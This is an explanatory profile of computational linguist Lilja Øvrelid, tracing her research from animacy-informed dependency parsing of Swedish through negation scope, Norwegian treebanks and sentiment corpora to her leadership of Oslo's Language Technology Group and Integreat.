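# Lilja Øvrelid: from parsing Scandinavian syntax to leading Oslo's Language Technology Group

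## Who is Lilja Øvrelid, and how did she come to lead Oslo's Language Technology Group?

Lilja Øvrelid is a computational linguist and a professor at the University of Oslo's Department of Informatics. She leads the department's Language Technology Group (LTG), which works on natural language processing, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. She also co-directs Integreat, a ten-year centre of excellence in machine learning with funding from the Research Council of Norway. JUS, a Norwegian provider of courses for lawyers, lists both leadership roles as current in its speaker biography *Lilja Øvrelid*, which was online in August 2026.

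On her University of Oslo staff page, Lilja Øvrelid describes her research as syntactic and semantic processing of text with machine learning. Her examples are dependency parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), negation analysis (finding what a word such as "not" applies to) and sentiment analysis (identifying opinions and whether they are positive or negative). She took these up in roughly that order. Language models, now a large part of the group's work, came later.

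### From Oslo to Gothenburg and back

Øvrelid wrote her doctorate in a department of Swedish. Her thesis, *Argument Differentiation* (Øvrelid, 2008), thanks the linguist Elisabet Engdahl for welcoming her to Gothenburg "over four years ago". She dated the acknowledgements 20 April 2008, so she must have moved from Oslo in early 2004 or a little before.

Engdahl was one of her two supervisors. The other was Joakim Nivre, a computational linguist who helped develop MaltParser, the dependency parsing program she used in her thesis. Øvrelid credits Engdahl with making her rethink "linguistic issues small and large", and Nivre, who was involved almost from the start, with contributing formal expertise and new ideas. She also belonged to the Swedish Graduate School of Language Technology (GSLT), which gave her courses and a circle of fellow doctoral students. She began to explore dependency parsing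 with one of them, Ebba Gustavii.

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "The dog chased a cat", it should link "dog" to "chased" as the subject and "cat" to "chased" as the object, and attach "the" and "a" to their nouns. "Chased" is at the top because it depends on no other word. The labeled links show who chased whom. If the parser swaps the subject and object labels, the links still connect the right words, but the parse wrongly makes the cat the chaser.

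Most parsers of this type learn from a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their syntactic structure. Annotators mark the structure by hand or correct a machine's first attempt. Øvrelid's parsing experiments used Talbanken05, a Swedish treebank. If a language has no treebank, such a parser has no annotated examples to learn from, however many people speak the language. Norwegian had little annotated material when Øvrelid returned to Oslo, and she later helped to produce more.

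During her doctorate she was also a guest researcher with the PIONIER project at Radboud University in Nijmegen. There she discussed animacy with Helen de Hoop, Monique Lamers, Peter de Swart and Sander Lestrade. Animacy is whether a noun refers to a living being, above all a person, or to a thing. Linguists care about it because subjects tend to be animate. It became one of the main topics of her thesis, where she found that such information makes a parser more accurate.

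She defended her thesis, *Argument Differentiation*, on 31 May 2008, according to the University of Gothenburg's record. The Department of Swedish published it as number 20 in its series *Data linguistica*, edited by Lars Borin.

She then took a research post in Potsdam, Germany, where she continued experimenting with parsers, before moving to the University of Oslo. She continued to collaborate with Nivre after her doctorate. The University of Oslo's publication list shows that they compared three parsers in 2020 and four in 2022, both times with Maja Buljan and Stephan Oepen. Those parsers represent a sentence's meaning as well as its grammar.

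Oepen also led the group that Øvrelid now heads, and his University of Oslo staff page, *Stephan Oepen*, gives his term as 2011 to 2017. Øvrelid was a professor by the summer of 2025, when the university's *Researcher in Natural Language Processing*, a job notice with an August deadline, listed her and Erik Velldal, both as professors, as contacts. The post involved extracting social and political events from text, which means identifying what happened and who took part.

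She also co-edited the *Proceedings of the 23rd Nordic Conference on Computational Linguistics* (NoDaLiDa) (Dobnik and Øvrelid, 2021). The volume includes an early paper on language models for Norwegian by Andrey Kutuzov, Jeremy Barnes, Velldal, Øvrelid and Oepen. All but Barnes are central to the account of the group below.

### The Language Technology Group

The Department of Informatics has 17 research groups in four sections, set up in 2020, according to an evaluation for the Research Council of Norway. LTG belongs to the Section for Machine Learning, which has five groups according to *Ledig stilling på Universitetet i Oslo*, the University of Oslo's notice for an associate professorship in LTG. The department has more than 1,800 bachelor's students, 600 master's students and about 75 tenured academics.

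LTG is a small part of that, but it has grown quickly. Kutuzov (2023), in *Language models under the hood*, a lunch talk at the university, counted about four permanent staff, two adjuncts, a postdoc, two researchers and eight doctoral students. The University of Oslo's *PhD Research Fellow in Natural Language Processing*, another job notice, lists five permanent faculty and around 20 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers by February 2026. The number of junior researchers rose by more than half while the permanent staff barely changed, and project money probably paid for most of that growth. The group also runs its own bachelor's and master's programmes, so its leader is responsible for teaching as well as research.

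Three colleagues recur throughout Øvrelid's Oslo work.

Erik Velldal, a professor in the group, has more than 25 years' experience of teaching and research in machine learning for human language, according to the University of Oslo. He has led SANT, a project on sentiment analysis, and takes part in Integreat and in two Norwegian centres for research-driven innovation, MediaFutures and NorwAI. He has co-written much of Øvrelid's research on negation and opinion.

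Stephan Oepen, also a professor, studied linguistics, Russian and German philology, and computer science before working in Saarbrücken and at Stanford. After leading LTG, he managed the machine learning section in 2020. Staff and students then elected him head of department for 2021–24. In early 2026 he was recruiting for LTG on an international mailing list, where he called the group "a happy and productive research environment".

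Andrey Kutuzov is an associate professor. In November 2020 he defended his thesis on using computers to trace how words change meaning over time, according to the University of Oslo. He has helped design and train several of the group's Norwegian language models. He has also managed the Norwegian part of High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), a European project that gathers very large collections of web text and trains models on them.

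A University of Oslo job notice from spring 2026, *Researcher in Natural Language Processing*, lists the group's main activities as event extraction, sentiment analysis, and training and testing language models. Grammatical analysis, where Øvrelid started, is no longer among them. The post was for a project with social scientists, who want to use language models to track changes in the moral values people express in political debate.

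### Language models, and a language with two spellings

A language model, as Kutuzov defines it in his talk, is any system that can estimate how likely a given word is to come next after a given sequence of words. After "The quick brown fox", a good model of English gives "jumps" a high probability. Such estimates also yield the probability of a whole text, because the chain rule of probability breaks it into one prediction per word:

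P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first word and P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. To generate text, a program such as a chatbot uses the model to calculate these probabilities, picks a likely word, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Other models, including the group's NorBERT models, learn to fill in words hidden during training, using the text on both sides of the gap. They are good at classifying text but of little use for writing it.

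Modern language models are neural networks that learn from raw text without hand annotation. They therefore avoid the treebank problem, but they need a great deal of text and computing power, and far less text is available online in Norwegian than in English. Kutuzov asked in 2023 who could afford 100,000 hours of processor time to train a large model for a mid-sized language, and his answer was publicly funded science. LTG has since taken this approach further. Sigma2, which runs Norway's national research computing, has an interest in the story, but it is a fact that the group has gained access to four of Europe's largest supercomputers. Sigma2's *Norwegian Language Technology Scales Up with Access to Europe’s Largest Supercomputers* (2025) reports that this access came through OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open models for the continent's languages.

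Norwegian is further complicated by its two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. During the centuries of union with Denmark, which ended in 1814, Norwegians wrote Danish. Some reformers afterwards wanted to keep that written language but bring it closer to educated Norwegian speech, and their gradual changes led to Bokmål ("book language"). The linguist Ivar Aasen instead collected dialects, mostly rural ones, from around the country, and in the middle of the nineteenth century used them to build a new standard, the ancestor of Nynorsk ("new Norwegian"). Parliament gave the two equal status in 1885, and both are still used, though most people write Bokmål.

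People who read one standard can easily read the other, but the differences cause more trouble for computers. "I" is "jeg" in Bokmål and "eg" in Nynorsk, "not" is "ikke" or "ikkje", and many endings differ. Anyone who builds a treebank or a test for Norwegian has to decide whether to do the work twice. Nynorsk also has fewer writers, so there is less text to learn from. The University of Oslo lists both written variants among the "lesser resourced" languages it wants the group's new doctoral fellow to study.

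### Integreat

Øvrelid's second post, at Integreat, the Norwegian Centre for Knowledge-driven Machine Learning, concerns the same shortage of data in a more general form. The University of Oslo, the University of Tromsø (now UiT) and the Norwegian Computing Center (NR), a research institute, run the centre together from 2023 to 2033, according to NR's *The Norwegian Centre for Knowledge-driven Machine Learning*.

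About 160 groups applied to the Research Council for the money in 2020, and 36 reached the second round, the statistician Ingrid Glad told alumni of the mathematics department in a talk (Glad 2023, *Norwegian centre for knowledge driven machine learning*). Nine, including Integreat, won funding in September 2022. The University of Oslo announced at the time that Integreat would receive €16 million over ten years, for a team of 30 researchers and a plan to train 80 doctoral students. The university also warned of cuts to all nine new centres, so the plan may have shrunk since.

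Arnoldo Frigessi was the first director, with Øvrelid and Robert Jenssen as co-directors. The plan in 2023 was for Glad to take over from Frigessi after three years. The centre divided its research into nine themes, including causal learning, ethics, and explainability and fairness. Another theme, "Language in Learning", is clearly in Øvrelid's field.

Glad begins the case for the centre by complaining that machine learning today learns mainly from data and often ignores what people already know about a problem. It therefore needs enormous amounts of carefully prepared data and a lot of energy, and its results can be hard to explain. Integreat's researchers want to build in existing knowledge, which may be exact, such as a mathematical model or a rule that two items must belong together, or less certain, such as a likely link. Glad argues that both kinds can make up for scarce or poor data,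 and that assumptions are easier to criticise when they are stated openly.

Fifteen years earlier, Øvrelid had worked with tendencies rather than strict rules in her thesis, where she enabled her parser to use the fact that subjects usually refer to people. It is easy to see why a centre of statisticians and logicians would want her as one of its directors.

It is much less clear whether the approach will work for language. In the same month as Glad's talk, Kutuzov attributed the progress of language models to more computing power, more data and a better network design, the transformer. He did not list built-in linguistic knowledge. Glad was describing the centre's ambitions in its first weeks, before it could have had results. Integreat's idea probably has the best chance where data are scarce, and some of its projects address that problem. The University of Oslo has advertised a postdoctoral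 post at Integreat, with a second affiliation to LTG, on preference learning for language models, particularly where data are limited. Preference learning means training a model on judgements about which of several answers is better, and such judgements are expensive to collect in any language.

Another project is on separating linguistic from factual knowledge in large language models. It was listed in a round of postdoctoral vacancies, with Kutuzov as the contact (Ramezani-Kebrya, 2025, *Integreat/University of Oslo*). The centre was still expanding in the summer of 2026, when it sought eight more doctoral fellows for projects across machine learning, statistics, logic, language technology and ethics (ILLC, *8 PhD positions in knowledge-driven machine learning at the University of Oslo*).

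## What did her early research show about how a parser tells subjects from objects?

The Swedish sentence "Samma erfarenhet gjorde engelsmännen" (word for word, "same experience made the-Englishmen") means "The Englishmen had the same experience". The object comes first and the subject last, and neither noun would change its form if the roles were reversed. A Swedish reader can tell that the Englishmen are the subject because people have experiences, not the other way around. In her thesis, Øvrelid used this sentence, from the Talbanken05 treebank, as an example of an error by a good parser, which labeled the Englishmen as the object.

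Swedish allows this order because only the finite verb (the one that carries the tense) has a fixed place in a main clause. It comes second, and almost anything can come before it. If something other than the subject comes first, the subject has to follow the verb. Nouns have the same form whether they are subjects or objects, and only some pronouns change, like "he" and "him" in English.

Some sentences are ambiguous even to people. Øvrelid (2008), in *Functional Features in Data-Driven Dependency Parsing*, gives the example "Vem såg Ida?", which can mean either "Who saw Ida?" or "Who did Ida see?". Adding a second verb removes the ambiguity. "Vem har sett Ida?" can only mean "Who has seen Ida?", and "Vem har Ida sett?" can only mean "Who has Ida seen?".

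Word order is a good clue most of the time. In the written part of Talbanken05, 77% of subjects come before their verb and 94% of objects come after it. A parser that learns from frequencies will pick up this pattern, so it should mislabel the exceptions. Øvrelid tested this by counting a parser's errors. The parser had labeled 446 subjects as objects, and 76.9% of these came after the verb, compared with 23% of all subjects. It had also labeled 309 objects as subjects, and a third of these came before the verb, compared with 6% of all objects.

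The other two thirds, which she had not expected, were objects in their normal place. Many were in clauses with no subject before the verb, such as "Glöm aldrig det löfte om trohet för livet" ("Never forget that promise of faithfulness for life"). The parser had learned that the subject follows the verb when nothing suitable comes before the verb, which is correct for Swedish. But it had no information that "glöm" is a command, so it labelled the promise as the subject.

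### Rules in one language, habits in another

Word order and word form could not settle these cases, so Øvrelid turned to tendencies in how people use a language, which linguists call soft constraints. Subjects tend to be animate. They also tend to be definite ("the dog" rather than "a dog"), because speakers usually start from something the listener already knows about.

A preference in Swedish can be a strict rule in another language. In Mam, a Mayan language, "The dog sees the woman" is ungrammatical because the object ranks above the subject in animacy. Navajo speakers avoid such sentences and use something closer to "The woman is seen by the dog". In many other languages, such sentences are grammatical but less common. Linguists disagreed about whether a difference in frequency is part of grammar. Øvrelid measured its effect by giving a parser one kind of information at a time, keeping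 everything else the same, and counting the errors that disappeared.

### How MaltParser builds a parse

MaltParser reads a sentence once, from left to right. It keeps words that may still need links on a stack, and the words it has yet to process in an input queue. At each step it considers the word on top of the stack and the next word in the queue, and takes one of four actions:

- Shift moves the next word onto the stack.
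- Reduce removes the top word from the stack.
- Left-arc makes the top word a dependent of the next word, labels the link and removes the top word.
- Right-arc makes the next word a dependent of the top word, labels the link and moves the next word onto the stack.

A correct parse of the example goes like this:

1. Shift "samma" ("same").
2. Left-arc: "samma" depends on "erfarenhet" ("experience").
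3. Shift "erfarenhet".
4. Left-arc: "erfarenhet" depends on "gjorde" ("made"), as its object.
5. Shift "gjorde".
6. Right-arc: "engelsmännen" depends on "gjorde", as its subject.

The parser chooses each action using a classifier that has learned from the treebank which action is right in which situation. It never goes back to change an action, so a wrong label at step 4 is permanent and makes a wrong label at step 6 more likely.

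In the original version, the classifier used only the words, their parts of speech and the links made so far. At step 4 its input was a noun, a verb and another noun, which looks like an ordinary sentence with the subject first. Øvrelid added five kinds of information: animacy, definiteness, case, finiteness and voice (whether a verb is active or passive). The input at step 4 then also indicated that "erfarenhet" does not refer to a person, "gjorde" is finite and "engelsmännen" refers to people.

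### What the extra information did

Øvrelid started from the MaltParser settings that had given the best results for Swedish in the CoNLL-X shared task, an international parsing competition. She and Nivre published a shorter version of the first experiments in 2007. The full set of experiments used all the written text in Talbanken05, 11,431 sentences of professional prose and student essays. She split the text into ten parts and tested the parser on each part after training it on the other nine, a method called ten-fold cross-validation.

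The main measure was the labeled attachment score, the percentage of words to which the parser gives both the right head and the right label. Øvrelid (2008), in *Linguistic features in data-driven dependency parsing*, reported these scores, first with information that human annotators had put into the treebank and then with information from automatic tools:

| Information added | From annotators | From automatic tools |
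|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92 | 84.92 |
| Definiteness | 85.02 | 85.03 |
| Animacy | 85.10 | 85.01 |
| Case | 85.13 | 85.11 |
| Finiteness and voice | 85.38 | 85.26 |
| All five | 85.68 | 85.54 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, but even the largest was only 0.76 points. Subjects improved more. For a single label such as "subject", the usual measure is the F-score, which combines precision P (the share of the parser's subjects that are right) with recall R (the share of the real subjects that it finds):

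F = 2PR / (P + R)

When the parser used all five kinds of information from annotators, its F-score for subjects rose from 90.25 to 91.80. This closed about 16% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 5% for the labeled attachment score.

The overall score changes so little because it counts every word equally. The parser's 755 confusions of subject and object affected only about 0.4% of the words, so correcting only these errors would have raised the score by about 0.4 points. Yet each one can reverse who did what to whom, while a wrong label on an adverb may hardly matter to a reader.

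In her thesis, Øvrelid also tested a version of the parser that used a sixth kind of information, the type of pronoun, and examined how often it confused subjects and objects. The new parser corrected 44.6% of the cases where the old one had labeled a subject as an object and 46.0% of the reverse cases, but it also made at least 94 new confusions. Overall, the number of subjects labeled as objects fell from 446 to 293 (34.3%), and the number of objects labeled as subjects fell from 309 to 215 (30.4%). These net reductions are still large, and they are a better measure of what a user would have noticed.

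This version had a labeled attachment score of 85.73, and the drop in confusions between subjects and objects explains less than a fifth of the gain. Case, for instance, did more to separate nouns from their modifiers than subjects from objects, because a Swedish noun in the genitive ("today's") usually modifies another noun. Øvrelid then added all the remaining annotation in the treebank, such as the meanings of adverbs and conjunctions. This raised the score to 86.32, about as large a gain as all the earlier additions combined, but the confusions barely changed, at 296 and 212.

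### Which clues mattered

Information about animacy helped the parser in the way linguists would predict. Of the subjects it no longer mislabelled as objects, 57.4% referred to people, compared with 19.3% of the objects it no longer mislabelled as subjects. Definiteness helped with sentences such as "Per-Ola Larsson is secretary", where the parser has to tell the subject from the noun that describes it. In Swedish, 89.6% of these describing nouns are indefinite.

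But the most useful single addition was finiteness, which reflects a strict rule rather than a tendency. Only an object can follow a non-finite verb such as "seen", while a subject can come right after a finite verb. Information about the verb corrected errors in sentences like the one about the Englishmen. Knowing whether a verb was finite helped slightly more than knowing its exact tense (85.33 against 85.27). Voice on its own made no significant difference, probably because fewer than one in ten verbs in the treebank are passive and the parser already handled most of those.

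The experiments show that animacy and definiteness help a parser even when it already has word order, and that combining these clues helps more than using either alone. They do not show that such soft constraints matter more than grammar.

The extra information also helps the parser compare words. Øvrelid tested this by limiting the information to the two words being considered, at the top of the stack and next in the queue. With animacy limited in this way, the number of subjects labeled as objects fell from 446 to only 419, compared with 388 without the limit. Many subjects refer to things, so knowing that a noun does is much more useful when a nearby noun refers to a person and would make a better subject.

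The added information also helped a second parser, MSTParser, which scores whole parses instead of building them step by step. Its score rose from 82.91 to 83.41, so the benefit was not limited to MaltParser. But animacy barely reduced how often it confused subjects and objects, plausibly because MSTParser did not use the labels it had already assigned as clues for the next one.

### Learning which nouns refer to people

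Human annotators had marked animacy and the other features in the treebank by hand, but a parser working on new text doesn't have those annotations. Ordinary software could already identify definiteness, case, finiteness and voice with about 97% accuracy or better. Animacy was harder, because the form of a Swedish noun doesn't show whether it refers to a person.

Øvrelid applied the soft constraint in reverse, reasoning that if people tend to be subjects, a noun that is often a subject probably refers to people. In her first experiments, she used only seven grammatical clues to classify a small set of frequent nouns, with about 95% accuracy. For the Swedish treebank she used more clues, including how often a noun was a subject, an object or the owner in a genitive phrase, and how often it was definite or plural. She collected these counts from Parole, a Swedish collection of 21.5 million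 words that she had parsed automatically. A program then classified each noun by comparing its counts with those of nouns already labelled for animacy.

For nouns that occurred more than ten times, the program was right 95.4% of the time. A program that always answered "inanimate" would also have scored above 90%, because more than nine in ten of the nouns were inanimate, but it would have made twice as many errors. The program was weaker at finding animate nouns. When Øvrelid applied it to the running text of the treebank, it recognised only 55.5% of the occurrences of animate common nouns, though 94.2% of those it marked as animate were right. A classifier that misses many animate nouns but rarely marks a noun as animate by mistake suits a parser, because a missing clue does less harm than a false one.

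The classifier's mistakes were often reasonable. According to Øvrelid, 53.1% of the inanimate nouns that it wrongly classed as animate were borderline cases, such as animals, collective nouns and vague or abstract nouns. In a separate experiment, nouns for organisations formed a group between people and things. Companies can decide and complain as people do, so the nouns for them behave grammatically somewhat like nouns for people.

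When simpler methods handled names and pronouns, the automatic information gave a labeled attachment score of 85.54 and an F-score of 91.32 for subjects. This kept about four fifths of the overall gain and two thirds of the gain on subjects. For common nouns alone, the automatic animacy labels worked marginally better than the human ones. For example, the classifier had labeled "candidates" inanimate, which happened to help the parser attach the rest of the phrase "candidates for municipal boards" correctly.

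These results answer most of the objection, but Øvrelid still gave the parser the correct part of speech for every word, which it would not have with new text.

### An idea that did not work

Verbs also tend to take certain kinds of subjects and objects. For example, people usually repair things and adopt people. Linguists call these tendencies selectional restrictions, and they seem useful for parsing. Øvrelid estimated them by counting how often each verb in the treebank had a person or a thing as its subject and as its object. She then labeled the verbs with strong enough tendencies.

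Adding the verb preferences to animacy did not help. Animacy alone had given a score of 85.10, and the combination scored between 85.04 and 85.06, whichever threshold she used. Without animacy, the verb labels made the parser significantly worse at finding the right heads, because it became less likely to attach words to verbs.

One problem was coverage. When she required perfect consistency, only 24.5% of the verbs in the running text received a label, and a single odd example could rule a verb out. "Write" lost its label for human subjects because of a sentence in which six countries signed a treaty ("skrev under", literally "wrote under"). She tried again with preferences from the much larger Parole collection, which covered 91.7% of the verbs, but still found no significant gain. She suggested that the data might be too sparse, or the division into people and things too coarse. After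 the second attempt, coarseness seems more likely. She concluded that a parser can use the animacy of nouns without information about the verb's preferences.

### Adding a hand-written grammar

MaltParser has no hand-written grammar and learns only from examples. At the University of Potsdam, Øvrelid worked with Jonas Kuhn and Kathrin Spreyer on combining such a parser with grammars written by linguists. Their 2009 paper, *Cross-framework parser stacking for data-driven dependency parsing*, used existing grammars of English and German based on Lexical Functional Grammar, a theory that treats "subject" and "object" as basic notions rather than positions in a sentence.

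In their method, parser stacking, they ran the grammar-based parser on every sentence in a treebank and converted its output into labeled links between words. They then gave MaltParser these links as additional clues, along with other information from the grammar such as case, gender and type of adverb. MaltParser still learned from the human annotation which action to take, so it could learn when to follow the grammar and when to ignore it.

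The labeled attachment score rose from 89.64 to 89.79 for English and from 85.97 to 87.78 for German, a 12.9% reduction in German errors. Both gains were statistically significant, but only the German one was large enough to matter much in practice.

German had more room for improvement. Its word order is freer than that of English and its case endings are often ambiguous, which creates a problem much like the one in Swedish. The grammar helped most where these features make parsing hard. The F-score rose from 78.04 to 84.31 for accusative objects and from 52.85 to 73.26 for the rarer dative objects.

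The grammar's analyses helped even when they differed from the treebank's. In "shares were traded", the English treebank attaches "shares" to "were", while the grammar attaches it to "traded". The grammar and the treebank gave different heads for roughly half of all subjects in both languages, yet subjects were among the labels that improved most. MaltParser evidently learned how one analysis corresponds to the other. Incomplete analyses also helped. The German grammar could not fully parse 30% of the sentences, but leaving out the fragments it produced for them lowered MaltParser's score from 87.78 to 87.54.

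This time the researchers also tested the parser with automatically assigned part-of-speech tags. The German score still rose from 84.14 to 85.72 and the English score from 88.56 to 88.77, so the benefit did not depend on perfect tags.

In a harder test, they also built a Dutch parser without a Dutch treebank. They parsed the German side of 100,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament, copied the links to the matching Dutch words and trained a parser on the result. The Dutch parser found the right head for 68.60% of words when the source was the stacked German parser, compared with 67.67% when it was ordinary MaltParser. Both figures are poor by the standards of a language with a treebank, but stacking still helped after several rounds of automatic processing and a change of language.

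Neural parsers have since made most of this feature design unnecessary. They represent each word as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of raw text, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Because nouns for people and nouns for things appear in different grammatical surroundings, as Øvrelid's classifier had shown, a neural parser can learn much of the difference without a separate label for animacy.

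## How did her Oslo research move from sentence structure to negation and opinion?

A program that collects findings from medical papers should treat "this gene may cause the disease" as speculation and "this gene does not cause the disease" as a denial. To do this, it has to find words like "may" and "not" and work out how much of the sentence they apply to. Øvrelid worked on this problem in Oslo with Erik Velldal and Stephan Oepen, and it gave her a practical use for the parsers she had worked on in Gothenburg and Potsdam.

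The three built their first system for a 2010 competition on speculation, or statements presented as uncertain. It tied for fourth among 24 systems at detecting uncertain sentences. Jonathon Read then joined them to improve the system and extend it to negation. *Speculation and Negation* (Velldal, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2012) describes this work. The team used BioScope, a collection of 20,924 sentences from biomedical abstracts, full papers and clinical reports. Annotators had marked each cue (a word or phrase that signals doubt or denial) and its scope (the part of the sentence it applies to).

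### Finding the cue, then its scope

More than 85% of the words that express doubt in BioScope also have other uses, so a list of cues is not enough. For example, "appeared" expresses caution in "the cells appeared normal" but means "occurred" in "the effect appeared within 30 minutes." The researchers trained a classifier to tell such uses apart by the few words on either side.

The classifier skipped any word that had never been a cue in the training data. Only 143 of about 17,600 different words had been cues, so the number of training examples fell from roughly 340,000 to 10,000, with no loss of accuracy. On new papers, its F-score for detecting uncertain sentences was 86.58, compared with 79.51 for labelling each word by its most common use. Grammatical information did not help with this step.

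It did help with scope. One BioScope sentence reads "The unknown amino acid may be used by these species", with "may" as the cue. The researchers wrote a small set of rules that work on the sentence's dependency tree:

1. Assume that the scope runs from the cue to the end of the sentence: "may be used by these species".
2. "May" is a modal verb, so follow the links from "may" to "be" and on to the main verb, "used".
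3. "Used" is passive, so extend the scope to the left to include the subject, "the unknown amino acid".

The scope is therefore the whole sentence, which matches the annotation. In an active clause such as "this might affect the results", the subject is outside the scope. The trees came from the stacked parser that Øvrelid had built with Kuhn and Spreyer, whose hand-written grammar marked "used" as passive.

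The other method uses a constituent tree, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. Three constituents in the example contain the cue: "may", "may be used by these species" and the whole sentence. A ranker, trained on the annotated scopes, scores each candidate and picks the best. Its clues include the candidate's place in the tree, its length and whether the verb is passive. The researchers wanted these clues to act as soft constraints, so that one could outweigh another, much as in Øvrelid's thesis.

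They tested both methods with the correct cues already supplied. These are the F-scores, counting a scope as right only if it matched the annotation exactly:

| Method | Speculation, new papers | Negation, full papers | Negation, clinical reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the cue to the end of the sentence | 46.95 | 31.12 | 91.43 |
| Rules | 66.60 | 65.69 | 90.86 |
| Ranker | 58.37 | 60.90 | 89.59 |
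| Both combined | 69.60 | 70.21 | 90.74 |

The ranker did worse than the rules on papers partly because its grammar could not parse nearly a fifth of the sentences in the speculation test. The combined system gave the ranker the rules' answer as an extra input, and used the rules alone when there was no parse. Grammar adds nothing on the clinical reports, because their sentences average fewer than eight words and the scope nearly always runs to the end of the sentence.

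When the combined system also had to find the cues, its F-score for speculation fell to 59.41. The best system in the 2010 competition had scored 57.32, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scoring is strict, since a single extra word makes a scope wrong, and people find the task hard too. Even when BioScope's two annotators had both marked a cue correctly, their scopes in the full papers matched with an F-score of only 62.50.

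Negation needed only a few new rules. For example, "no" applies to its noun and everything that depends on that noun. On full papers the complete system scored 62.98, compared with 40.72 for an earlier system by Roser Morante and Walter Daelemans. The comparison somewhat favors the Oslo system, because its developers had consulted the same papers when writing their rules. For instance, they had a rule for leaving out citations in brackets, which the earlier system lacked.

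Velldal and colleagues could find a cue from nearby words alone, but they needed a parse to find its scope in a long sentence. The quality of the parse also mattered. Their parser had been trained on financial news, and when they prepared its input with tools made for biomedical text, the rules' F-score for speculation in the full papers rose from 66.31 to 72.31.

### A treebank for Norwegian

All of this relied on English treebanks, English grammars and a large annotated English corpus. Norwegian had no public treebank until 2014, when the National Library of Norway released the Norwegian Dependency Treebank, which it had developed with the University of Oslo. Ostad (2014), in *The Norwegian Dependency Treebank (NDT) release*, put its size at about 600,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), half in Bokmål and half in Nynorsk.

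Øvrelid described the treebank with Per Erik Solberg, Arne Skjærholt, Kristin Hagen and Janne Bondi Johannessen. Most of the text is from newspapers, with some government reports, parliamentary transcripts and blogs. An existing program, the Oslo-Bergen Tagger, assigned initial word classes and forms, and annotators corrected these and added the syntax. Solberg, Skjærholt and colleagues (2014) trained four parsers on the treebank and found it about as consistent and as easy to parse as other large ones.

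Øvrelid could now return to her thesis question of how much information about word forms helps a parser, this time with part-of-speech tags assigned by a program. In *Optimizing a PoS Tagset for Norwegian Dependency Parsing*, Hohle, Øvrelid and Velldal (2017) added definiteness to the tags for Bokmål nouns, and the labeled attachment score rose from 87.01 to 88.27. It reached 88.81 when they also added case and the distinction between proper and common nouns. Parsing improved even though the tagger made slightly more mistakes with the richer tags.

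In Swedish, definiteness had added only 0.10 points. The Norwegian gain was probably larger because the original tags were coarse, with a single tag for all nouns. But when the tags included every available feature, their number rose to 368, the tagger's accuracy fell from 97.47% to 93.48%, and the parser scored only 87.15.

The treebank followed a Norwegian reference grammar, which made it hard to compare with treebanks for other languages. Øvrelid and Petter Hohle therefore converted the Bokmål half, about 311,000 tokens, to Universal Dependencies, an international scheme with the same labels for every language. *Universal Dependencies for Norwegian* (2016) describes the conversion and reports the first tagging and parsing results on the converted text. They had to change the links between words as well as the labels, because the schemes differ on which word depends on which. In "har sett"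 ("has seen"), the original treebank makes "sett" depend on "har", while Universal Dependencies reverses the link. The current Universal Dependencies versions for Bokmål and Nynorsk are still converted automatically from the 2014 treebank, according to data.norge.no's *Norwegian UD treebank*.

In *Joint UD Parsing of Norwegian Bokmål and Nynorsk*, Velldal, Øvrelid and Hohle (2017) used the two halves, now in the same format, to test whether the two written standards need separate parsers. A parser trained on one standard did badly on the other, but a parser trained on both did better on each than one trained on that standard alone. Developers of Norwegian software could therefore use one parser instead of two, and Nynorsk parsing could benefit from the Bokmål data.

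### From a review score to a graph of opinions

Velldal and Øvrelid had meanwhile started working on opinions, for which Norwegian again had no training data. *NoReC* (2017), their paper with Eivind Alexander Bergem, Cathrine Stadsnes, Samia Touileb and Fredrik Jørgensen, presented more than 35,000 reviews of films, books, restaurants, games and other products, collected from major Norwegian news sources for the SANT project. Each review came with the critic's own score from 1 to 6, so nobody had to annotate it by hand.

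In 2020, Øvrelid, Petter Mæhlum, Jeremy Barnes and Velldal released NoReC_fine, a smaller corpus with the individual opinions marked. The markings can show that a critic liked the actors and hated the plot, a detail lost in an overall score of 3. The corpus has 11,437 sentences, with 11,115 expressions of opinion and 8,923 targets (what the opinion is about). Only 1,128 holders (whose opinion it is) appear in the text, probably because the holder is usually the critic, who rarely needs to say so. About two thirds of the opinions are positive.

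Researchers had usually split opinion analysis into smaller tasks, such as finding only the targets. In *Structured Sentiment Analysis as Dependency Graph Parsing* (2021), Barnes, Robin Kurtz, Oepen, Øvrelid and Velldal argued that this had become counterproductive, because success at one part is weak evidence that a program understands the whole opinion. They proposed using a parser to find all the parts together.

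An example from a follow-up paper, "Nowadays I actually enjoy the bad acting", contains two opinions. In the first, the holder is "I", the expression centres on "enjoy", the target is "the bad acting" and the polarity is positive. In the second, the expression is "bad", the target is "acting", the polarity is negative and no holder is stated.

In the graph of the first opinion, "enjoy" is at the top and is labeled positive. One arrow goes from it to "I", labeled "holder", and another to "acting", labeled "target". "The" and "bad" are attached to "acting" because they belong to the same target. For the second opinion, "bad" is labeled negative and has a "target" arrow to "acting". "Acting" now has arrows from both "enjoy" and "bad". An ordinary dependency tree does not allow this, because each word in it depends on only one other, so the researchers needed a parser that could produce graphs.

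They used a design that Kurtz, Oepen and Marco Kuhlmann had already applied to negation. Unlike MaltParser, it does not build the structure step by step. A neural network turns each word into two lists of numbers, one for its role as a head (h) and one for its role as a dependent (d). The parser then scores every possible arrow from word i to word j:

score(i, j) = hᵢᵀ U dⱼ

U contains weights learned in training, and gives a separate score for each label and for "no arrow".

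On the Norwegian reviews, these were the F-scores of the better version of the graph parser, of the 2020 model released with the corpus, and of RACL-BERT, the strongest of the earlier systems in the comparison:

| What the system has to find | 2020 model | RACL-BERT | Graph parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | 42.4 | – | 60.4 |
| Target | 31.3 | 47.2 | 54.8 |
| Expression | 31.3 | 56.3 | 55.5 |
| Exact target and its polarity | – | 30.3 | 31.9 |
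| The whole opinion | – | – | 31.2 |

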